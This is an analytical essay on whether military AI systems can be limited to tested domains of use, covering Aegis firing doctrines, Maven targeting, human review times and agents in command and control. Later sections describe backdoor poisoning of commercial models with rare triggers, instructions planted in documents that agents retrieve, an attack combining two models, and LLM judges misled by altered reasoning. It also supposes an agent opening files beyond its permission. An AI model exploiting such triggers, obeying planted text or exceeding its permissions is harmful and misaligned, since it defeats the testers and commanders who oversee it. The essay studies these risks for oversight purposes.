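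Lindsay developed the point in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, after ChatGPT had raised expectations for AI again. He observes that most impressive applications of AI come from the commercial world, where companies have data, many opportunities for training, and laws that they and their customers obey. War is confused, rare and famously lawless. He concludes that military AI will be more likely to work where stable procedures already exist, and that armed forces will create more such procedures to accommodate it.

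Air combat meets Goldfarb and Lindsay's two conditions unusually well. A dogfight has a clear winner, and the agents that flew the X-62A had learned from "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Where physics is enough to build a realistic simulator, developers can create much of the data that war does not provide, but they have no similar source for the deception planner.

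How rare such problems are also depends on how finely a staff divides its work. "Win the campaign" is not a well-defined problem, but a campaign contains thousands of smaller problems that are, such as routing trucks and scheduling repairs. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim therefore seems too strong for military work in general. But dividing the campaign into parts itself takes judgment, and the parts affect each other. For example, the shortest supply route may reveal where the next attack will come.

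They also expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, an adversary will "attempt to change the problem". No opponent could do that in AlphaDogfight, since everyone had to fight with guns at close range. A real air force that kept losing such fights could shoot from beyond visual range, attack the airfields or avoid air combat altogether. Lindsay's later article makes a similar point about drone swarms, which might quickly defeat a present-day infantry company but would give infantry a strong reason to change.

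This limits how long an original solution stays useful. A dogfighting agent's domain includes the assumption that the enemy will come close enough for a dogfight. Someone has to keep checking that assumption, because the agent may keep a perfect record inside the domain while the enemy wins outside it.

### Is the scope defined and understood?

Probasco and colleagues turn the requirement into a question for commanders: how well defined and understood is the system's scope, including what it should not do? In 2025, CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, published a report built on the same framework, which also covers whether the training data support the system's conclusions and how people will interact with it. "Understood" goes beyond the Defense Innovation Board's wording by covering people like the vehicle finder's analyst, who may never have heard of the program's limits.

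Probasco and colleagues' example of a clear scope is a tool that calculates which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. It has one task, and a tester can check the result by going to the point and looking. The researchers contrast it with demonstrations of products built on large language models that look more like an all-purpose "battle buddy". One such assistant might identify enemy units, search for facts about a country, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues don't object to using language models for decision support, but they want developers to limit each product to a defined set of tested tasks. Otherwise, they warn, operators will probably use the system for things it wasn't tested on.

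People who hope for unforeseen options can answer that such an assistant is useful because its domain is broad. A staff that allows only the tasks it has already thought of may miss a connection between intelligence and supply that no one asked about. The staff can reduce this risk by defining the domain by what may be done with an output. An approved use might be "suggest plans for human planners to develop, without sending orders to any unit". That wording strictly limits the effects of the assistant's ideas while leaving the ideas themselves mostly unrestricted. A bad idea would then only waste some of the planners' time, provided that they examine it and don't defer to the machine.

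Empty wording is easier to recognise than the argument suggests, because a reader can ask for an example of a use that falls outside the domain. Predicting the weather is outside the domain of the sniper's tool. For a system that "supports commanders in complex and unforeseen situations", nobody can name a military use that falls outside, so testers have no defined set of uses to sample from. Probasco and colleagues begin their paper with a much older example of the same fault. When King Croesus asked an oracle whether he should attack the Persians, it told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and destroyed his own empire.

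## Can a fixed domain work when people are too slow to check?

Armed forces want AI for speed as well as for original ideas. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile already knows that it has to identify the missile and shoot it down. The difficulty is doing so in time.

Suppose the ship's radar first detects the missile 24 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in 80 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 27. If the radar takes five seconds to establish a track, and the ship's interceptor takes another five to reach the missile 5 kilometres from the ship, an officer has about 53 seconds to approve the shot in the slower case and 11 in the faster one. An officer who takes ten seconds over each approval could deal with five slow missiles arriving together, but only one fast one.

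### Speed makes the written limits more important

Developers write the domain of use beforehand, so it doesn't delay a commander during an attack. It then has to replace checks that a person would otherwise make.

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that a human checker catches, and *w* the share of right outputs that the checker mistakenly overturns. After the check, the share of wrong decisions is:

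*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the checker catches 80 per cent of its mistakes and never overturns a right output. Then 0.2 per cent of decisions are wrong, rising to 1 per cent if nobody has time to check. To get back to 0.2 per cent without a checker, the developers must either improve the system or narrow its domain to conditions in which it is already that accurate. They also need more evidence: about 1,500 trials for a bound of 0.2 per cent, compared with about 300 for a bound of 1 per cent, by the earlier rule for trials without a failure.

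A check can also cause more mistakes than it prevents, which happens in this example once the checker overturns more than about 0.8 per cent of the right outputs. But rejecting a right output and accepting a wrong one are seldom equally serious. A commander can often order a withheld air strike later but can't undo a mistaken one, whereas a ship may sink if its crew wrongly holds fire.

Mistakes in setting the limits also do more harm when people are too slow to check. Software with a faulty rule repeats the mistake on every matching radar track and on every ship that carries it, whereas an officer who misjudges one track may judge the next one correctly. If the rule is too broad, as Patriot's was in 2003, the system may fire at friendly aircraft. If it is too narrow, the system may ignore a missile that flies faster than the designers expected, and the crew has 11 seconds to notice that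 the system hasn't responded.

The designers may also leave out a limit. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. With a written limit on continuous running time, the crews would have known to restart it sooner.

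### Phalanx and Aegis

Navies have relied on automatic defences for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx and Aegis among the American systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. Ships use it as a last defence at close range. Aegis is a larger system that controls a ship's radar and missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, it covers every step "from detection to kill", and its radar can track more than 100 targets.

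The armed forces handed this work to computers in stages. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, traces this shift to SAGE, an early American air-defence computer (CNAS 2021). At first SAGE showed operators which defences were within range of a target, and the operators gave the orders. Later it could send updates directly to the units that would fire.

Aegis crews have a similar choice of how much to automate. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the crew can turn on several sets of rules, called doctrines, separately or together. One automatically sends a friend-or-foe query to aircraft in a chosen area. Another labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and reply. Under the "Auto SM" doctrine, the system identifies threatening targets and alerts the crew, who then engage them manually. Under "Auto-Special", it fires at any threat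 that meets set parameters unless a person halts it.

A hypothetical rule for automatic firing might cover one sector of sky east of a ship, out to 20 kilometres. Within that sector, the system may fire at an object that flies below 100 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second, heads for the ship and does not identify itself as friendly. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres and 240 metres per second fails at least the altitude and speed conditions.

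A commander activates the rule when an attack seems likely. At that point, the commander has time to check flight schedules and the positions of friendly aircraft to judge whether anything other than a missile could meet the rule during the next hour or so. A person therefore still checks the domain, though not each track. The power to halt an engagement adds less protection, because someone who needs ten seconds to understand a track has only one second left to act when a missile allows 11 seconds to respond.

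Ship defence suits this arrangement unusually well. Radar measures speed, height and course directly, and few harmless objects fly low and fast towards a warship. The purpose stays the same from one war to the next. Testers can fire at target drones and see whether the system hits them, so they have a clear test oracle. CSET says Aegis and Patriot have been widely viewed as successful since the late 1980s, despite some notable disasters.

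In one of those disasters, in 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and replaced it with their own wrong judgment. On that account, people with little time overturned a correct output, the mistake that *w* measures. This is a reason to doubt that adding a hurried human decision always makes a system safer.

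The *Vincennes* also shows that a rule that would be safe in an empty ocean needs much more care under an air route. The Aegis crew can change the sectors and parameters, but only within the options the designers provided. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system.

### A much wider domain

Software for choosing targets and planning operations takes in far more varied data than a ship's radar does. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes such decision support systems as drawing on sensor reports, images, intelligence, weather, supply records and social media. These systems should also be able to take in new kinds of data that become available during an operation, and let users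 redesign their own displays and workflows. Once a person approves a target, Maven can send an artillery unit the target details and the order to fire.

These features help a staff that faces a new situation, but they make the domain hard to fix in advance. Nobody can test the system on a kind of data that doesn't exist yet. A tester of a targeting system would also have to consider every combination of sources that a user might connect, whereas the imaginary ship rule has only four or five quantities to vary.

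Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Their figure comes from a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Kahn and colleagues cite the same analysis, so their account is not independent confirmation. They identify the 2003 team as a cell for time-critical targets and call the two teams' performance comparable. But they also say the corps cut the time needed by a factor of 100, whereas Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say it cut the number of people by that factor.

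The comparison is good evidence that a small team can now run a large process, but weaker evidence of how much of the reduction in staff is due to AI, because the teams worked 19 years apart with different networks and sensors. Neither account gives an error rate for either team. The gain also took time. The corps began experimenting with Maven in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the first test didn't go especially well.

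By early 2026, every American combatant command had licences for Maven. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran that year to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

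Commanders can't choose how quickly they must respond to an incoming missile, but they control much of the pace of their own targeting. American air planning, for example, works on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. It has lasted because planners must match every target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut one step, allocating aircraft, from 12 to 18 hours to a few. A commander could use the time saved to strike sooner or to examine the plan more carefully.

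Slow manual work also produces errors. Air staffs often keep target lists in separate spreadsheets, so a building that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list may still be a target in another's old copy. A shared database could remove that danger and speed up the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would let software schedule the aircraft, a problem they compare to planning parcel deliveries, but leave the choice of weapons to experienced people. A separate domain for each step is easier to write and test than one for the whole cycle.

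Some strikes do have a deadline. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who learns that a target is about to move and asks the software for options using only the aircraft already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast, so the software revises its estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer must then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They can't do this well unless they have time to question the estimate.

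### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

The time people have to question each recommendation depends on how many there are. If a system makes 1,000 a day (a round number, not a measured rate for Maven), reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 42 people. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them all in under six hours.

A reviewer with 20 minutes to check a target can open the original image, check its date, look for a second source and compare the location with the current no-strike list, while a reviewer with 20 seconds can read the system's summary and perhaps notice something absurd. If both approve the target, a record that lists only approvals won't show how thoroughly each of them checked it.

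A smaller staff can spend less time checking each recommendation. If 2,000 people each work 12 hours on the day's 1,000 recommendations, they can spend 24 hours of labour on each. Twenty people can spend about 14 minutes, if they do nothing else. Much of the work in 2003 was presumably collecting and retyping information, which software can do without any loss of judgment. But cutting staff also removes people who might have noticed a mistake while retyping.

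A staff can save time by carefully reviewing only the most dangerous cases. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are near civilian buildings, spending 20 minutes on each of those and 20 seconds on each of the rest takes about 38 hours, or one shift for five people. The rule that sorts the targets then becomes one of the most important limits in the system. If the map it relies on omits a new clinic, a target next door will get only a 20-second review.

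People disagree about how often such hurried reviews happen. Early reports about Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In a footnote citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues say that this was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set those levels, because accepting a lower confidence score puts more people on the list before any reviewer sees a name.

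### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg read the new version, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The latest public version is from 2018, so outsiders can't check the quoted passages in context.

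According to Bloomberg, the doctrine describes an expected shift from today's systems, in which a person initiates each action, to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It gives speed as a reason, stating that the pace of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The argument that speed requires automatic action is strong for missile defence, where a person may have no time to act. It is weaker for planned attacks, because a force that chooses to produce more targets than its staff can examine has created part of the time pressure itself. Some of the pressure may still come from an enemy who moves quickly and makes delay dangerous. Even where speed does require automatic action, somebody has to set the conditions for it, and set them more carefully than if a person were going to check each result.

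The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine suggests that AI could improve accuracy by comparing data about a target from several sources. Targeting experts similarly suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare a target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

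Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". These statements are compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a commander can be in charge of decisions about 1,000 targets in a day without having looked closely at any of them.

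### Does human approval work as a check?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that a fixed domain works at high speed. They argue that a decision support system shapes the choice before a person sees it, by selecting and ranking the options, and that people under time pressure find its recommendations hard to verify. They want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours of work a day at each stage, so in practice the proposal would require either a larger staff or fewer targets.

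The 2003 Patriot incidents give these doubts some support. CSET reports that in some of them the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

Kahn and colleagues tested how far better-prepared people defer to AI. In May 2025, they asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed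 to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

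Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it probably includes many trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. It covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number one would expect if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

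Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice in the experiment was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Operators can be misled in the same way when a targeting system is operating outside its domain, because they still know it as the system that passed its tests.

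The results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, though the study can't show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and they also scored much better than the public in the practice rounds. The task was short and had a visible right answer, unlike a judgment about who is inside a building. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. These errors may be important for a reviewer who sees only the targets on a list.

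However, Kahn and colleagues cite an older review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So *c* in the formula may fall as *e* falls. A reviewer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one closely, so a change in conditions would be easiest to miss then.

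### Circuit breakers

The Defense Innovation Board accepted in 2019 that people can't be in the loop all the time, because of the number of interactions, the time and the cost. It worried especially that AI systems reacting to an adversary's AI systems might escalate a conflict faster than leaders could arrange an "off-ramp", a political or diplomatic step that eases tension.

The Board modelled its remedy on the stock market's "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices reach preset thresholds. The halt can be triggered without judging whether the trades were sensible, and it gives people time to find out why something unusual is happening. As military equivalents, the Board suggested limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorisation.

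The Board also debated whether people must be able to switch off an AI weapon after activating it. Brookings reports that the discussion centered on whether such weapons would have to be slow enough for a person to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some members thought the draft left too much to chance, and the Board amended it to require "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

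A financial exchange can halt all its traders at once, but a military circuit breaker stops only the side that uses it. Suppose a ship's automatic defence pauses after firing at ten objects in a minute. An enemy who learns this can send ten cheap drones, then a missile during the pause. A limit on where a ship's defence may fire is therefore safer than a limit on how often it may fire.

Pauses suit targeting support better, because a delay of a few hours is usually acceptable. Suppose a staff takes 50 of each day's 1,000 recommendations at random, spends 20 minutes checking each, and pauses the system if at least two are wrong. The checks take about 17 hours of work a day. If the system's normal error rate is 0.5 per cent, the staff will pause it unnecessarily about once in 38 days. If a change in conditions raises the rate to 5 per cent, the chance of a pause is 72 per cent on the first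 day and 92 per cent by the end of the second. Until the pause, the system will produce about 50 wrong recommendations a day, and most of them will reach reviewers who have 20 seconds to spot the mistake.

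## Can general-purpose models and agents be given a domain of use?

The vehicle finder and the ship's firing rule each do one job, but a large language model can do a different job with each request. Armed forces used to name a use, buy a system for it, test the system in that use and then approve it. With a general-purpose model, the developer finishes training the model before anyone in the armed forces names a use for it.

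An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes earlier American military AI as mostly separate projects, for jobs such as recognising images or automating office work. The Pentagon is now connecting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, with cloud computing and operational data on its classified networks. One programme, GenAI.mil, offers such models to the whole Department. A force that once had a separate system to test for each use may now have one model and no count of its uses, because any request can be a new one.

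### A domain for each application

The main reply is that the domain belongs to each application and not to the model. An application is the model together with what a force puts around it for a particular job, such as its instructions, its data sources, its screen and the people who use its output. Here are three applications of one imaginary model:

| Application | What goes in | What people may do with the output | How testers can judge it |
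|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise maintenance reports | English reports on one type of truck | Plan the week's repairs | Compare it with the full reports |
| Translate radio messages | Transcripts in two listed languages | Choose which messages a linguist reads first | Compare it with linguists' translations |
| Suggest targets | Any intelligence about the theatre | Start a review by a targeting officer | Often there is no right answer to compare it with |

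Testers can sample truck reports and radio transcripts, but "any intelligence about the theatre" is too vague to sample from. Good results on truck reports are almost no evidence that a model will work well on targets, even though its parameters are the same in both uses.

Khlaaf, who in 2023 proposed extending operational design domains to AI in general, gave a version of this reply. She wrote that a general model intended for use in many fields needs a risk assessment for each intended use. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. In her view, nobody has to evaluate a model on every conceivable task before approving it for one.

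Her version of the domain has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. For each application, assessors go through the categories, list the hazards they find and rate each one by severity and likelihood. Developers then add safeguards, and the assessors rate the hazards again until no unacceptable risk remains.

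These categories help people notice hazards, but they have no ranges like the vehicle finder's 300 to 1,500 metres, so testers have nothing to sample from. "Security and Defence" is one entry in a list of 17 fields, and an armed force would have to divide it much further, as Khlaaf encourages users to do. She also left estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper and called it an open problem.

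Testers have to gather evidence again for each application, but the amount can vary with the stakes. Safety engineers grade functions by how often they may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) reproduces a scale whose lowest grade allows up to one failure in ten demands and whose highest allows at most one in 10,000. By the earlier rule for trials without a failure, the lowest grade requires about 30 trials and the highest about 30,000. A force that tested the model itself for every use at once would have to meet the strictest grade for all of them.

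An application with an open text box doesn't restrict its users to its domain. A mechanic could ask the truck program to plan an ambush if it had a text box, but not easily if its only control were a button marked "summarise". A contract that permits "any lawful use" doesn't restrict users to a domain either, because it names no application.

When applications share one model, an update by the developer also puts the evidence for all 40 of them in doubt at once. The applications may also be wrong in the same cases. If three of them check the same fact and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If a flaw in the shared model causes the mistakes, all three could be wrong together in as many as one case in 20.

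### The case against commercial models

Some critics would keep commercial models out of military systems even for a narrow application. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) first objects that companies train these models on personal data about civilians, which they have collected from the web or bought. Attackers can extract some of this data by querying the model, and an enemy could use it to find and target people. This argument concerns national security more than domains of use, since the data can leak however narrowly a force uses the model.

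Their second argument is about attacks that tests are unlikely to detect. Because companies train models on enormous amounts of web text, an attacker can plant material that changes a model's behaviour, sometimes only in response to a particular input. If one ordinary input in a million triggered the change, a test of 3,000 random inputs would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, so the model would almost certainly pass. But an enemy who planted the material could supply that input whenever it was useful.

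Khlaaf and colleagues also object that commercial models lack the full record of each part's origin that military and safety-critical systems normally need. The makers of these models can't provide one for all the data or for the work of the many people who rated the outputs during training. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". They suggest that armed forces may have to separate military AI from commercial models completely. They concede that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data.

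Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, extended the criticism to testing. A traditional safety case argues that a system is safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment, much like a domain of use. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have kept the term but now apply it to general capability tests and red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful outputs. In their view, good results on puzzles or generic tasks can't show that a system is fit for command or for finding targets.

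That seems right as a rule for approving an application. General tests can still help to reject one, because a model that often confuses dates in ordinary documents is a poor candidate for planning an operation. Khlaaf's own comments sometimes have the fault she criticises. In a statement about generative AI in targeting, she said that such systems often reach only 50 per cent accuracy but did not name the task, which makes the figure as hard to use as a general benchmark.

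Khlaaf and West are also concerned about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They want elected representatives and regulators to decide, using numbers from engineers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the Pentagon's contracts call on AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future products. The contracts justify this by citing the companies' expertise. That expertise is real, but a company that forecasts a serious danger may lose sales. Khlaaf called the companies' claimed forecasting skill dubious.

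### The case for adopting them

Officials who favour rapid adoption point to results in the field. Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a second platform for data had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during the 2026 campaign Operation Epic Fury. The number is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show the error rate, how many targets the same staff could have handled without the software, or how much general-purpose models contributed compared with databases and image classifiers.

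The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes an analyst who called the Pentagon's access to these models "long overdue". It also quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A unit that wants the software now could easily see a separate written domain of use for every application as one of those barriers.

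A better argument for broad access than the number of strikes is that people discover uses by trying things, and staff who must describe every use beforehand will try fewer. Staff without an approved model may also turn to a public one. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves quote Craig Martell, a former head of Stanley's office, who compared typing something into a public AI tool to publishing it. A model on a classified network removes much of that danger, even if nobody has tested it for the job.

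The two sides often have different applications in mind. Khlaaf and her co-authors write mainly about intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where a mistake can kill people who never learn that a model was involved. Experimenting is much safer when a model is writing the first draft of a training schedule, because the person who asked for it can see its mistakes. A force could allow open experiments with drafting and require a tested domain of use for targeting, but it would need some way to stop drafts from being used as target lists.

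### Eight things that testers assume

An application-level domain works best when the force fixes the inputs, tools and permitted outputs in advance. But an agent selects some of these while it runs, and it may store notes that affect its later work.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects military testing. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting a goal to adjusting the plan as events unfold. The researchers interviewed a dozen experts and screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, from which they extracted 240 testing practices. The practices cover eight subjects, including performance, security and teamwork with people, and range from testing a single component to monitoring a system in service.

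For each practice, the researchers asked what has to be true of a system for the test result to mean anything. They kept an assumption only if the description of the practice stated or directly implied it. That left eight assumptions in four groups, and they argue that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test samples from each | The agent builds its own sequence of actions, and similar actions can have very different effects |
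| Specifiability | They can list the inputs beforehand | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Tools and further agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | New memories alter behaviour without a new software version |
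| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent splits its goal into subtasks and reorders them |
| Composability | Parts that passed their tests behave the same way together | Agents pass each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Hidden reasoning, delegation and speed leave the person less to go on |

The researchers illustrate the first assumption with an imaginary agent that tracks the condition of units across a theatre and recommends new assignments. It recommends moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also recommends removing the unit that screens the main attacking force an hour before the attack, which leaves that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts outputs by type puts both reassignments in one class and samples only one, so the agent passes if the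 tester samples the maintenance unit's move.

Testers could add a class for moves that expose a force about to attack, once somebody had thought of it. But the danger depends on the timing and the rest of the plan, so the same move might be harmless two days earlier. Listing the units and data feeds doesn't list all the ways to combine them. Richard and colleagues conclude that the force has to define which moves the agent has authority to propose, because otherwise the agent will use whatever authority its tools give it.

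### The picture that changes between watches

In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. It looks for gaps in the picture and decides which radars, aircraft or allied networks to query to fill them.

Suppose testers run the same exercise with and without jamming to measure how much jamming harms this picture. Under jamming, the agent consults different sources and the picture gets worse. The testers can't tell from this result how much of the damage came from the jamming and how much from a poor choice of sources. They would need many runs and a record of every source the agent used, and even then it would be easier to establish which sources were associated with bad results than which ones caused them.

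The stability problem appears when one watch relieves another. The new officer inherits the agent's observations and its inferences from earlier observations, and the screen doesn't distinguish them. A submarine that a sonar operator heard an hour ago may look the same as one that the agent has inferred is still nearby. The stored inferences also influence what the agent does next, but because the software version hasn't changed, the Navy's records show an unchanged system and nobody orders a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the old test results valid, but it would remove the continuity between watches that the Navy wanted from the agent.

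Long tasks make an agent's results more variable. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 82 per cent for 20 steps and 61 per cent for 50. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what comes later. If memory also carries over between trials, 300 trials may provide much less information than the earlier calculation assumed. Testers can wipe the memory before each trial, but then the agent they test differs from the one people plan to use.

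Combining agents adds mistakes that no single agent makes. In a planning scenario, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan can be sound on its own but assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which an attacker combined two AI models. The combination produced unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied with fewer than 3 per cent of the attacker's requests. The experiment shows that testing parts separately can mislead, but it involved a deliberate attacker and no military staff, so it does not show how often such tests would mislead in a headquarters.

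### A narrow role can still be assured

Richard and colleagues think the argument that connects test evidence to a claim about the system in service fails. A team can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. They conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about such systems' behaviour, but that testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature.

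The first of the ten claims that Richard and colleagues propose is that the agent "is trusted for a delimited C2 role and context", where C2 means command and control. For the agent that reassigns units, that role might be to suggest to one staff officer how to move supply and maintenance units within one named area, using three named databases. If the software gives the agent no way to propose moving a combat unit, testers can leave out the case in which the agent exposes the attacking force. Other claims would require testers to measure how much results vary between identical runs, and to show that software checks the agent's most consequential actions against rules before the agent carries them out. Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues suggest managing the remaining uncertainty by setting expiry conditions and making someone responsible for it.

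Testers would have to judge the agent's steps as well as its final answer, since an agent can reach an acceptable plan after consulting a file it had no permission to open. Reading thousands of records of those steps takes a lot of labour, so researchers have tried using another language model as the judge. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge performed well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for exploring and sorting cases, but not for certification.

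They look to the operational design domain of self-driving cars as a model for the narrow role, but have two doubts about borrowing it. The first is that a carmaker can specify weather, road types and speeds in advance, while a commander operates in a contested space that is hard to describe that way. The second is that the setting is adversarial. An enemy can change the mix of conditions and, with agents, can also exploit the documents they retrieve, which may contain text that an agent treats as an instruction. Checking a document's format won't detect this, because the text can be well formed.

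The first doubt is weaker for a narrow role. A staff can list the area, databases and units for the supply agent about as easily as a carmaker can list roads, but it couldn't do the same for an agent that plans a whole campaign. The second doubt applies to both agents, because an enemy might plant text in a supply database too, but the worst result for the supply agent is a bad proposal about trucks.

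Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They inferred how well each assumption holds for agents from descriptions of agents and test methods, and most of the literature they used predates the use of agents in the field. They read only public documents, so they may have missed solutions in classified programmes and informal practices among test teams. Their study therefore identifies what a test result depends on but gives little indication of how large the errors are, and an assumption can be false without doing much harm. One direct check would be to compare how a fresh copy of an agent and a copy with a month of memories perform on the same 300 tasks.

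### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme of AI agents for commanders, on 25 June 2026, without waiting for those experiments. The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, and its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes the programme as a key element of its AI Acceleration Strategy. Stanley's office leads the programme together with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

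According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists planning, predictive targeting and decision support among their tasks. The agent in the naval scenario also searches for information continuously, so the doubts about inputs and memory probably apply to at least part of the programme.

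The publicly reported limits mostly concern human authority over the agents. The Department says humans will supervise the agents and Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Stanley, quoted in CDO Magazine, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Richard and colleagues quote a commitment to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

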